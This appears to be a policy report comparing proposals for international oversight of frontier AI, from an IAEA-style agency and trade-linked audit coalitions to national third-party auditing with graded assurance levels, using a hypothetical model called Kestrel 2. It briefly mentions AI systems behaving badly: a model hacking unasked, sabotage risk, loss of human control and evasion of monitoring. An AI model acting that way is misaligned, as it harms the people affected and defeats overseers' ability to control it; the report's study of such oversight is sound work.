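The IAEA cannot force its way into a building. If a state turns inspectors away, they can only report the refusal. The later steps can also be slow. Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant became public.

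### An equivalent for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could build an International AI Agency with the same three tasks as the IAEA. Belfield expects it to grow in five phases. First, state institutes evaluate frontier models. Second, they set up ways to share data and test together. Third, governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards. Fourth, the agency begins to monitor compliance, initially only by checking that companies have published what they promised to publish. Finally, inspectors visit the largest data centres.

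By the end of 2026 the International Network was running joint tests, which are part of Belfield's second phase. The third phase has lagged. At the Seoul summit, governments hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready by February 2025, but even the Paris Call's common framework has still not been written.

| IAEA step | Counterpart for AI | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
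| Safeguards agreement | A state lets the agency monitor its frontier developers and their largest data centres | No such agreement |
| State declaration | Developers notify their government of very large training runs, and the government informs the agency | Some national and EU reporting duties, but no international register |
| Measurement and inspection | The agency checks data-centre usage, and evaluators test the model | State institutes test some models, mostly by arrangement with developers |
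| Additional Protocol | Inspectors look for undeclared training runs and undisclosed models | No international power to do so |
| Finding by the Board | Member states decide whether a government is enforcing the standards | No body with this role |
| Referral to the Security Council | Referral, or a stop to exports of advanced chips | Chip export controls that do not depend on safety tests |

The Call's signatories want states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Belfield's agency would instead base its checks on the amount of computing in a training run, with extra scrutiny above about 10²⁶ operations. He accepts that capability is the more direct measure, but developers know the size of a training run before it begins, and they often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it.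 The two triggers could work together, with evaluators using computing power to choose which models to examine and the response depending on the capabilities they find.

The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries outside IAEA safeguards, and Belfield also proposes a counterpart for AI chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Stockpiling would not protect a country for long, because newer chips quickly overtake old ones. The restriction would cover only about one chip in 400,000 worldwide, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected.

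The IAEA's work on peaceful nuclear technology gives countries without weapons ambitions a reason to join, and Belfield wants his agency to share the benefits of AI in the same way. This matters to many of the governments whose votes a UN agency would need. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited before the Barbados summit. At the summit, Guterres proposed a fund to help countries test AI systems under local conditions. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's Scientific Panel, said that models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many languages, including African and Caribbean Creole ones. A developer that tests only in English could easily miss this.

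### When a model crosses a threshold

Suppose such an agency exists, and its members have agreed that a model crosses the cyber threshold if it breaks into a well-defended practice network without human help in at least one run out of ten. Kestrel's developer is planning a much larger successor, Kestrel 2.

A developer whose training run will take more than 10²⁶ operations notifies its government in advance. It also submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators have to write. The government declares the run to the agency. During training, the agency compares the declaration with usage reports from the data centre, as a nuclear inspector compares a storeroom with the accounts. If the data centre has done far more work than the developer declared, it may also have been used to train an undeclared model.

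Evaluators from the national institute test Kestrel 2 during training and again at the end. In the final round it breaks into the practice network in 14 runs out of 100. The developer objects that this could be bad luck, and the objection has some merit, because a model with a true success rate of 9 per cent would do at least this well about one time in sixteen. The evaluators need more runs, and they need a rule, written beforehand, on who gets the benefit of the doubt until those runs are finished.

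If the result holds, the agency convenes its member states. The Call specifies no further steps. Under Belfield's plan, the national regulator would then act and could demand more tests, further training or stronger safeguards before allowing a release. Other countries would have reason to watch the regulator closely, since Kestrel 2 could attack computers anywhere.

If the regulator approves the release anyway, the agency's members could find that the country has failed to enforce the standard, and chip exporters could suspend deliveries. This would hinder the developer's next model more than Kestrel 2, because Kestrel 2 and the chips used to train and run it already exist. An order from the home government would work much faster than an export ban against a dangerous model that is already finished, but in this case that government is refusing to act.

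### What the UN already has

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a forum for governments. The Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The American delegate called both bodies an overreach of the UN's mandate.

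The Panel's mandate is to assess and summarise existing research on non-military AI. It has no power to test a model or demand a developer's records. Climate researchers have plenty of data, but researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get it from the companies that hold it. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, raises this problem about panels of this kind.

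In September the Panel published a brief on the loss of human control over AI. It covered safety practices in fields such as aviation and medicine, including independent audits and incident reporting. The Panel warned that these practices might not be enough as autonomous systems become more capable and harder to monitor, according to WAM's *غوتيريش يرحب بإطلاق مبادرة دولية لضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. An agency built around audits could therefore work as intended and still fail to keep a very capable system under control.

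The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027. Governments can use it to discuss standards and build support for them, but it cannot impose standards or check whether anyone follows them. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, said that governments could give them stronger roles only at a review in 2027 or 2028. He added that member states can bring a resolution to the General Assembly at any time.

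A plenary meeting of the Assembly was due on 15 December 2026. The Assembly has 193 members, none of which has a veto. It could vote to open negotiations on an agency, but it could not order a developer to submit to tests, because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

A vote in November suggests how difficult the negotiations might be. An Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. But Russia had promoted the resolution against Western resistance, according to RT's *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026), so some of the 57 may have been voting against the sponsor. Several EU countries had signed the Call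 two months earlier.

Guterres wanted the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. He said in Barbados that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power to a few companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Supporters of an agency can treat this as a reason to build one, though sceptics can fairly ask why it should be built at the UN.

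### Counting uranium and counting models

Nuclear material is scarce and hard to produce, and an inspector can weigh it. If someone removes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a store, the remaining stock weighs 25 kilograms less. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that someone can copy overnight while leaving the original in place, so an inspector who finds the declared copy intact learns nothing about other copies. A developer can also change a model's behaviour with a little further training or by connecting it to a new tool, whereas enriching uranium further requires more physical processing.

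Belfield replies that inspectors should focus on how the model is made. A frontier training run needs enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. He cites a projection that the largest run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in the production of AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control.

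This is a good answer for new frontier models, but it does little about copies of old ones. It also assumes that frontier models will continue to need far more computing power than most organisations can assemble. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread across many sites removed that need.

Even if the agency could count every chip, it would have no threshold equivalent to the 8 kilograms of plutonium. Physicists can estimate how much material a bomb requires, but there is no agreed figure for how often a model must succeed at a cyberattack before it threatens other countries. The one-in-ten threshold for Kestrel 2 was arbitrary. Critics also object that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield answers that the main governments already recognise serious risks to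 national security, and that evaluations will supply the missing evidence. Evaluations can measure how often a model breaks in, but governments would still have to decide what rate is unacceptable.

### The years it could take

The IAEA gained its present powers gradually. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It agreed on the model for comprehensive inspections in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding, and the Additional Protocol came forty years after the founding. An AI agency founded in 2028 that developed at the same speed would agree on its inspection rules in about 2041.

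States and companies both have reasons to delay. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory during the Cold War. In the 1990s, American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared it would expose their trade secrets. AI developers have similar secrets to protect.

Belfield finds the IAEA's history encouraging because a modest agency gradually acquired intrusive powers, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. He also thinks governments can begin without a treaty by making more use of their existing state institutes. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the UN focus on problems that national rules cannot handle, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

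Incident reporting could start soon, since a government needs nobody's permission to report an attack on its own computers. Inspection is harder to introduce gradually. Two of the largest increases in the IAEA's powers followed a new treaty and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and an AI agency might have to wait for a comparable shock.

### The states with a veto

The NPT does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to accept comprehensive safeguards. All five have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to the IAEA. A similar arrangement for AI would be nearly useless if it exempted the United States and China from inspections, because most frontier developers work in those two countries.

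These five countries are also the permanent members of the Security Council, and each can veto sanctions. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council only urged North Korea to comply. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb. If an AI agency reported the United States or China to the Council, that country could veto sanctions against itself.

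Supporters have two replies, the first of which is that rivals have cooperated before. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reminded the Security Council that competing countries had come together in the past when they faced a powerful new technology, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The NPT is a good example, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of it while aiming missiles at each other. But they were asking other countries to give up weapons that they would keep, whereas an AI agency would need the two leading powers to accept limits on their own companies.

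Belfield's reply is to bypass the Council. Countries that make chips and chip-making equipment can stop exporting them without a UN vote, and they would use the agency's finding to decide when to do so. This could work against a country that imports its chips. It would be far weaker against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and China already faces export controls and is trying to make its own chips. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely than a universal one. That agency could set standards and inspect its own members, but it would not be the UN institution that Stubb and Støre asked states to explore.

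## The case for a coalition of states that ties market access to audits

A few states could start an audit regime without waiting for the UN. They would agree on minimum standards and buy AI products only from countries that enforce them, so other governments would have to join or lose the trade. Countries already face a similar choice in aviation, banking and shipping, which provides some evidence of how well the threat works.

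### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the organisation would check whether a country's AI regulation meets the agreed standard, and the country's own regulator would deal with the developers. The proposal does not cover military and intelligence systems.

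Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could begin with only partial agreement on standards. For Kestrel's developer, the scheme might work like this:

1. The founding states agree on what each member must regulate. Trager and colleagues sketch three licences. One is for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The others are for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
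2. Kestrel's home country writes these licences into law. Before training, the developer tells the regulator what data and hardware it will use, and either the developer or a third party evaluates the risks.
3. The organisation examines the country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them.
4. If the country fails, member states ban imports of its AI and of goods made with it. They can also stop selling it advanced chips.

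The sketch lets developers evaluate their own models. Unless the coalition's founding states write independent testing into the standard, a country could earn its certificate without a behavioural audit.

A country that punishes another loses some trade itself, so each government has a reason to leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that went on importing uncertified AI would lose its own certificate, so governments would enforce the rules by default and need to agree among themselves to stop. This works only while the large markets take part. A former OECD chief of staff recalls in IPS Journal, a political magazine, that the 2021 agreement on a 15 per cent minimum corporate tax unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States.

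Certifying countries also keeps foreign inspectors away from developers' secrets. If Kestrel's developer had found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power, only its home regulator would need to know. Small countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. However, the certificate applies to the regulator rather than the model. A competent regulator can still miss a fault in Kestrel, and the importing countries might not test it again.

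The ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be the hardest part to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model designed its brakes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments find software harder to control than physical goods. Stopping a foreign developer from selling access to the model itself would be easier, since that involves contracts and payments, but people could still download open-weight models.

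### What happens when a country fails an aviation audit

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, has audited governments' oversight of aviation since the late 1990s. It publishes a score for each country and warns of any "significant safety concern". ICAO explains that such a warning means the state is not supervising its aviation industry well enough. It does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is dangerous.

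ICAO cannot ban an airline, but national regulators can. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess whether other countries' regulators, rather than individual airlines, followed ICAO standards. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists the eight elements it checks, including the country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors and its ability to resolve safety problems. The FAA then publishes a rating for each country it assesses, which is Category 1 if the country meets the standards and Category 2 if it does not.

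Trager and colleagues note that the FAA can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country fails its safety assessment, but the usual penalty is milder. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones or sell seats on their flights through American partners. After an assessment in 2018, Costa Rica lost the Category 1 rating it had held since 1996, and its airlines could no longer open new American routes, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Israeli airlines could expand again once Israel regained Category 1, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*.

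A coalition could copy this milder penalty. If Kestrel's home country lost its certificate, the developer could keep selling Kestrel abroad but could not introduce Kestrel 2 there. Existing customers would keep their service, but the penalty would still hurt the developer within months, because AI models become outdated much faster than airline routes.

Some countries improve after a poor result. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in its 2023 ICAO audit and 91.45 per cent after a follow-up visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. But this is a single case, and ICAO also helped by approving Nigeria's plan to fix the problems, so advice may have contributed more to the improvement than fear of lost business.

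The worldwide results are less impressive. Countries scored an average of 68.67 per cent in ICAO's report on 2022 to 2024, about 25 years after the audits began. The average reached 69 per cent in 2025, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*. Asian Aviation reported that one of the greatest weaknesses is in resolving known safety problems. A government can therefore leave a fault in place after an audit has found it.

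The audits are also infrequent. ICAO counted 97 activities over three years, including workshops and remote checks, and postponed ten at the request of the states concerned. That pace would be too slow for AI, for the same reason a three-year ISO certificate is.

Trager and colleagues cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers in 2019. This is weak evidence for audits, because the International Civil Aviation Organization audited states for only the last two decades of that period, and aircraft and navigation also improved greatly.

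The FAA has had trouble deciding how much warning to give countries before downgrading them. In 2022 it began letting countries at risk of a downgrade fix their problems first, but suspended the policy two years later because the parties involved found it unclear, according to Aviation Week. A warning period gives honest governments time to hire inspectors, but it also lets careless ones put off fixing problems until they are threatened with a downgrade.

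### The grey list and the ports

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. Officials from other countries assess each country against 40 recommendations. They also judge how well it achieves 11 outcomes, because a government can pass a good law and fail to enforce it. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and puts the worst cases on a blacklist. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and completed 34 actions to get off it.

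The evidence that listing changes what governments do is better here. The political scientist Julia Morse concluded in 2019 that the FATF's list had prompted banks to move money away from listed countries, and that many more countries had criminalised financing terrorism as a result. According to FATF figures that Trager and colleagues cite, 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They add that money laundering trends are inherently hard to measure, so it is much less certain that the new laws have reduced the crime.

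An AI list could have the same weakness, since a government could set up a licensing office to satisfy the assessors but give it only three employees. The list might also have less force than the FATF's, at least at first. Banks must check their customers by law and can face large fines, so they have good reason to avoid doing business with a listed country. A company that buys an AI model usually has no such duty.

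The coalition would also have to decide who approves an unfavourable report. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, recommends the practice under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, where an independent technical body prepares the assessment and members approve it by "consensus minus one", so the country under assessment cannot block the result. The same writer points out that the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, works because its members are officials with similar jobs. But few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

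The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits member states on their compliance with its shipping rules. Like ICAO, it relies on governments to act on the results. Port authorities can delay, detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues claim that this motivates governments. They cite the IMO's own statement that the consequences can be "serious and far reaching", but no measurement of what changed after audits. Shipowners can also register their ships in a country with laxer rules. An AI developer could similarly try to move its training to an uncertified country, although the chip restrictions would make that harder.

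A broader study offers some support for trade penalties. Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, but those on trade and finance had done better. Trager and colleagues take this as encouragement to link AI standards to trade law. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because a finding about trade agreements may not hold for a safety agreement with a trade penalty attached.

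### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Since a coalition also needs something to enforce, it could adopt the more detailed audit requirements of Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. After reviewing earlier proposals, they recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers could continue work on the largest models only if state institutes judged the risks acceptable. It has five main parts:

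- AI safety institutes set a threshold for training compute and revise it as algorithms improve. The main thresholds in the earlier proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.
- Institutes or other public bodies test models above the threshold, with grey-box or white-box access, at intervals during development.
- Accredited private auditors examine the developer's security and governance. They check its defences against theft of the weights, its procedures for managing risk, and whether its staff take safety seriously.
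- Cloud providers identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses.
- If an institute finds an unacceptable risk, the state makes the developer pause.

The treaty would require the developer to convince the institute that the risk is acceptable. The institute could demand a safety case with a numerical limit on risk. As an example, Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

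Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for Kestrel. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the UK institute's warning that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An institute might never approve a large model if it took its duty literally, or might accept very little evidence if it were under pressure to approve.

The institutes would probably need to recognise one another's results, since a government may give only its own institute full access to its country's models. Mutual recognition would avoid repeated tests and protect secrets, but an American institute would then judge American models on behalf of countries that compete with the United States. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out some inspections to reduce suspicion.

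Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would ideally cover military systems, and they consider American and Chinese membership necessary for it to be effective. Trager and colleagues set themselves an easier task by leaving out military AI and allowing a small group of states to start. The two plans could still be combined. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and a share in AI's benefits as the most promising incentives to join, but their treaty includes no trade penalty, and Trager and colleagues' certification scheme could supply one.

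### OpenAI's proposal

In May 2026, as President Trump arrived in China for talks with Xi Jinping, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. He compared it to the IAEA, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. Governments could build it by linking the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with institutes in other countries. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. It was unclear whether the White House would accept a Chinese role.

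In July, Sam Altman proposed an American-led forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. That access would be an incentive to join, whereas Trager and colleagues would close members' markets to developers from uncertified countries. Altman's offer would appeal most to countries that cannot build frontier models, and less to China, which can. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a system that rewards members with products like its own.

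It is unclear what would happen after a bad test result. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's June blueprint for American law would make CAISI's evaluations of the most capable models mandatory but would not let CAISI approve or block a release. If the international body followed that approach, its testers could only recommend repairs, even if they discovered that Kestrel 2 breaks into hospitals. OpenAI has separately promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which would require some institution to have stronger powers.

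China's place in the plan has also become less clear. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described a US-led framework "built on democratic values" and did not mention China. On 21 September, OpenAI again called for the United States to lead a coalition on standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). The company also proposed common measures for classifying incidents in testing and after release (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). A common scale for incidents would be useful with or without China, but an agreement to restrict trade would be very different if China were in the coalition.

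### When a penalty is large enough

A simple example shows why a coalition might need a penalty. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to have their developers audited. Audits make both states safer but slow developers down, so a state gains an advantage if only the other one accepts them. The table shows how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first.

| Outcome | No penalty | Penalty of 1.5 for abstaining |
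|---|---|---|
| Both accept audits | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A abstains, B accepts | 4, 1 | 2.5, 1 |
| A accepts, B abstains | 1, 4 | 1, 2.5 |
| Neither accepts | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Without a penalty, A does better by abstaining whatever B does. If B accepts audits, A gets 4 by abstaining instead of 3, and if B abstains, A gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both abstain and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both accepted audits.

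Abstaining gains a state exactly 1 whether or not the other state accepts, so any penalty above 1 makes accepting the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, A gets 3 for accepting and 2.5 for abstaining if B accepts. If B abstains, A gets 1 for accepting and 0.5 for abstaining. B faces the same payoffs, so both states now accept.

This assumes that other countries will punish A and B even if both abstain. If only audited states are willing to punish, A and B escape punishment when both abstain, and each gets 2. If one accepted audits while the other abstained, it would fall to 1, so neither wants to go first. Several states could avoid this problem by joining at the same time.

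The penalty may also have to be larger than 1. If an audited state loses 0.5 by giving up an abstainer's products, it gets only 0.5 when the other state abstains, so the penalty must exceed 1.5 to make joining worthwhile. A state might instead pretend to audit its developers. If it has an even chance of being caught, it faces half the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed 2 to deter it.

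The values are invented, and real governments would disagree about them. A government that expects AI to determine who wins its next war might value abstaining alone at 10, so the penalty would have to exceed 7. Another might accept audits without any penalty because it fears that unaudited models will damage its own banks and hospitals.

### Trade law, legitimacy and rival blocs

An excluded country could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the import ban is unlawful discrimination. Trager and colleagues reply that trade law allows measures to protect life, health and essential security, and favours rules based on international standards. They think a ban that reduced the risks would probably pass the WTO's necessity test. The result would also depend on whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

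A dispute over shrimp suggests how the scheme could be challenged under trade law. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries not certified as protecting sea turtles, partly because the ban excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then made its rules more flexible, and the revised ban survived a second challenge in 2001. An AI coalition could reduce its legal risk by admitting any model that had passed an equivalent audit, even if the model's home country did not meet the coalition's standards. But this would put less pressure on that country's government to improve its regulation.

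Excluded governments may also object that a few rich countries have written rules for everyone else. Trager and colleagues concede that a small club would have less legitimacy and other states might be less willing to comply. They propose a board with seats for countries that have no frontier developers, and technical help for regulators. Kyrgyzstan received similar help with aviation after ICAO audited it in 2016. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials, and the country resolved its safety concern. The coalition could also accept different laws that achieve comparable results, as members of the Anti-Bribery Convention do, but neither this nor technical help would give latecomers a say in the original standards.

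The excluded countries could instead form a bloc with its own certificates. A developer shut out of one market would then sell in the other, which would weaken the penalty. In the two-state example, if trade with a rival bloc made up for 0.8 of the 1.5 penalty, the remaining 0.7 would be too small to change A's decision. OpenAI's language about "democracies and like-minded nations" sharing evaluations could encourage such a split.

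Trager and colleagues answer that countries could share a global minimum while allies hold one another to stricter rules. Aviation already works this way. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet at least ICAO's standards, and the United States runs its own assessments in addition to ICAO's. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers agree more about aviation safety than about AI. Bringing China in at the start, as Lehane suggested in May, would make a rival bloc less likely, but the founders would then have to agree on the standards with China before they could certify anyone.

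## The case for independent auditors under national law

A government can require audits of AI developers without waiting for an international agreement. It can pass a law that makes developers give qualified outside auditors access, appoint an authority to supervise those auditors, and later arrange with other countries to accept one another's results. Supporters often compare this approach to financial auditing. Private firms audit companies' books and national regulators, rather than a global body, supervise the auditors, yet investors abroad still rely on the results.

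The January 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan of this kind. Brundage and colleagues argue for leaving most of the work to private auditors because governments struggle to hire and keep people who can test frontier models, and adapt slowly when the models change. They add that a state that wrote the rules, did the testing and imposed the penalties would have a great deal of power over AI. They still want governments to set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones.

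British and American government institutes have already found faults that developers fixed before release, so the case against state testers is weaker than it seems. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which test models and would probably get more work if audits became compulsory.

### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

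- intentional misuse, such as a criminal using Kestrel to break into a computer;
- unintended behaviour, such as Kestrel breaking in unasked;
- poor information security, which could let a rival steal the model;
- harm that develops between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures. The list covered every case except those that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills by relying on AI.

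Brundage and colleagues see these risks as further reasons to examine the whole company as well as its models. Kestrel might refuse to write an attack program, but a criminal could split the job into harmless-looking pieces and request each in a separate conversation. Or the developer might guard its public service well but store the weights carelessly, so a thief could steal them and run Kestrel without safeguards. According to the proposal, at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

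The proposal is mainly for models whose weights stay private. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that only some of it applies to open-weight models.

### What each assurance level lets a reader believe

A high assurance level does not mean that a developer is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor. The table shows what a reader can conclude at each of the four levels.

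| Level | Example of a finding | What the reader still takes on trust | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability in this system | The company's statements are true, and its staff do what its documents describe | Already |
| Moderate | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this model | The parts examined are typical of the rest, and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
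| High | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the upper two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

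Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the limited level. METR received three kinds of private evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from this evidence, but it depended on Anthropic to supply the evidence.

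Suppose Kestrel's developer ran its hacking test under five settings and published only the lowest score. An auditor at the limited level might never find out. At the moderate level, she would read samples of the test logs and repeat some of the tests, so she would have a good chance of noticing. But she could still miss a more capable version the developer had trained in secret. To find that, she would need the full accounts of computing use that come with the high level.

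Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Neither is likely to expose deliberate fraud, so even if every developer followed the recommendation, the public would still depend on the developers' honesty. The higher levels are hard to reach because an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, and even small things can be important. For example, one employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a small change could switch off a safety feature.

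### Access and continuous checking

To protect developers' secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could work on monitored laptops, with each auditor seeing only part of the sensitive material. Companies planning a merger often take a similar approach, letting a small "clean team" read each other's sensitive files while keeping that team out of business decisions.

The developer should promise not to keep the auditor's questions or train on them without permission. It should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft report, but the auditor should choose the methods and be free to widen the inquiry. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

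Auditors might examine safety culture and management once or twice a year, and carry out a further review after a new training run, a release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor settings that can change overnight, such as Kestrel's filters and tools. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. Auditing every adjustment would never end, but if only large ones were audited, a developer could change Kestrel's behaviour substantially through many small updates.

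The proposal also leaves open what auditors should judge developers against, since existing laws contain few detailed safety standards. Brundage and colleagues mention one possible solution, in which the government sets a maximum level of risk and private bodies work out how to stay below it, though the government would still have to choose that level.

Until a general law exists, Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. This would give large suppliers a reason to cooperate, but it would not apply to developers that sell nothing to governments.

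### Who writes the audit standards

Manheim and colleagues think that fixed audit standards become outdated and can also do harm, because different bodies publish inconsistent standards and companies ignore them. The standing board they propose would revise test methods and have auditors examine whether staff feel able to raise safety problems. There is a precedent in aviation, where safety assessors ask employees how important safety is in their own work.

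Manheim and colleagues warn that inconsistent national rules for medicines have duplicated work and raised costs, harming poorer countries most. The same could happen if every country created its own AI audit board, unless the boards coordinated their methods. AI companies could also gain control of a board, as drug companies have sometimes done with medicines regulators.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, announced a much broader framework in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It wants independent, highly qualified auditors, full access to models and data, attention to effects in different parts of the world, and public findings. Its auditors would examine the entire supply chain, including the mining of rare earths in Africa. Supply-chain harms deserve scrutiny, but someone who can test Kestrel for hacking may know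 nothing about mines, so an audit of both would need very different specialists.

IPIE and Brundage and colleagues also disagree about publication. IPIE wants the findings and recommendations to be public, whereas Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a standard summary to everyone else. They want the auditor to confirm that the summary is fair, so that the company can't use it to hide embarrassing results.

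### How one country could accept another's audit

Electrical products provide a working example of mutual recognition. A company that makes kettles in China and wants to sell them in Germany can use the CB Scheme, in which certification bodies from more than fifty countries take part. China and the United States are both represented. The process has four main steps:

1. An approved laboratory tests the kettle against an international safety standard. For example, it checks that the kettle does not overheat dangerously when someone switches it on empty.
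2. A Chinese certification body issues a certificate and a report in the scheme's standard format.
3. The manufacturer takes these to a German certification body, which looks for any national requirements that the tests did not cover.
4. If everything is in order, the German body grants its own safety mark without repeating the tests.

Experts from other members regularly inspect the laboratories and certification bodies, so the German body has some reason to trust a laboratory it has never visited.

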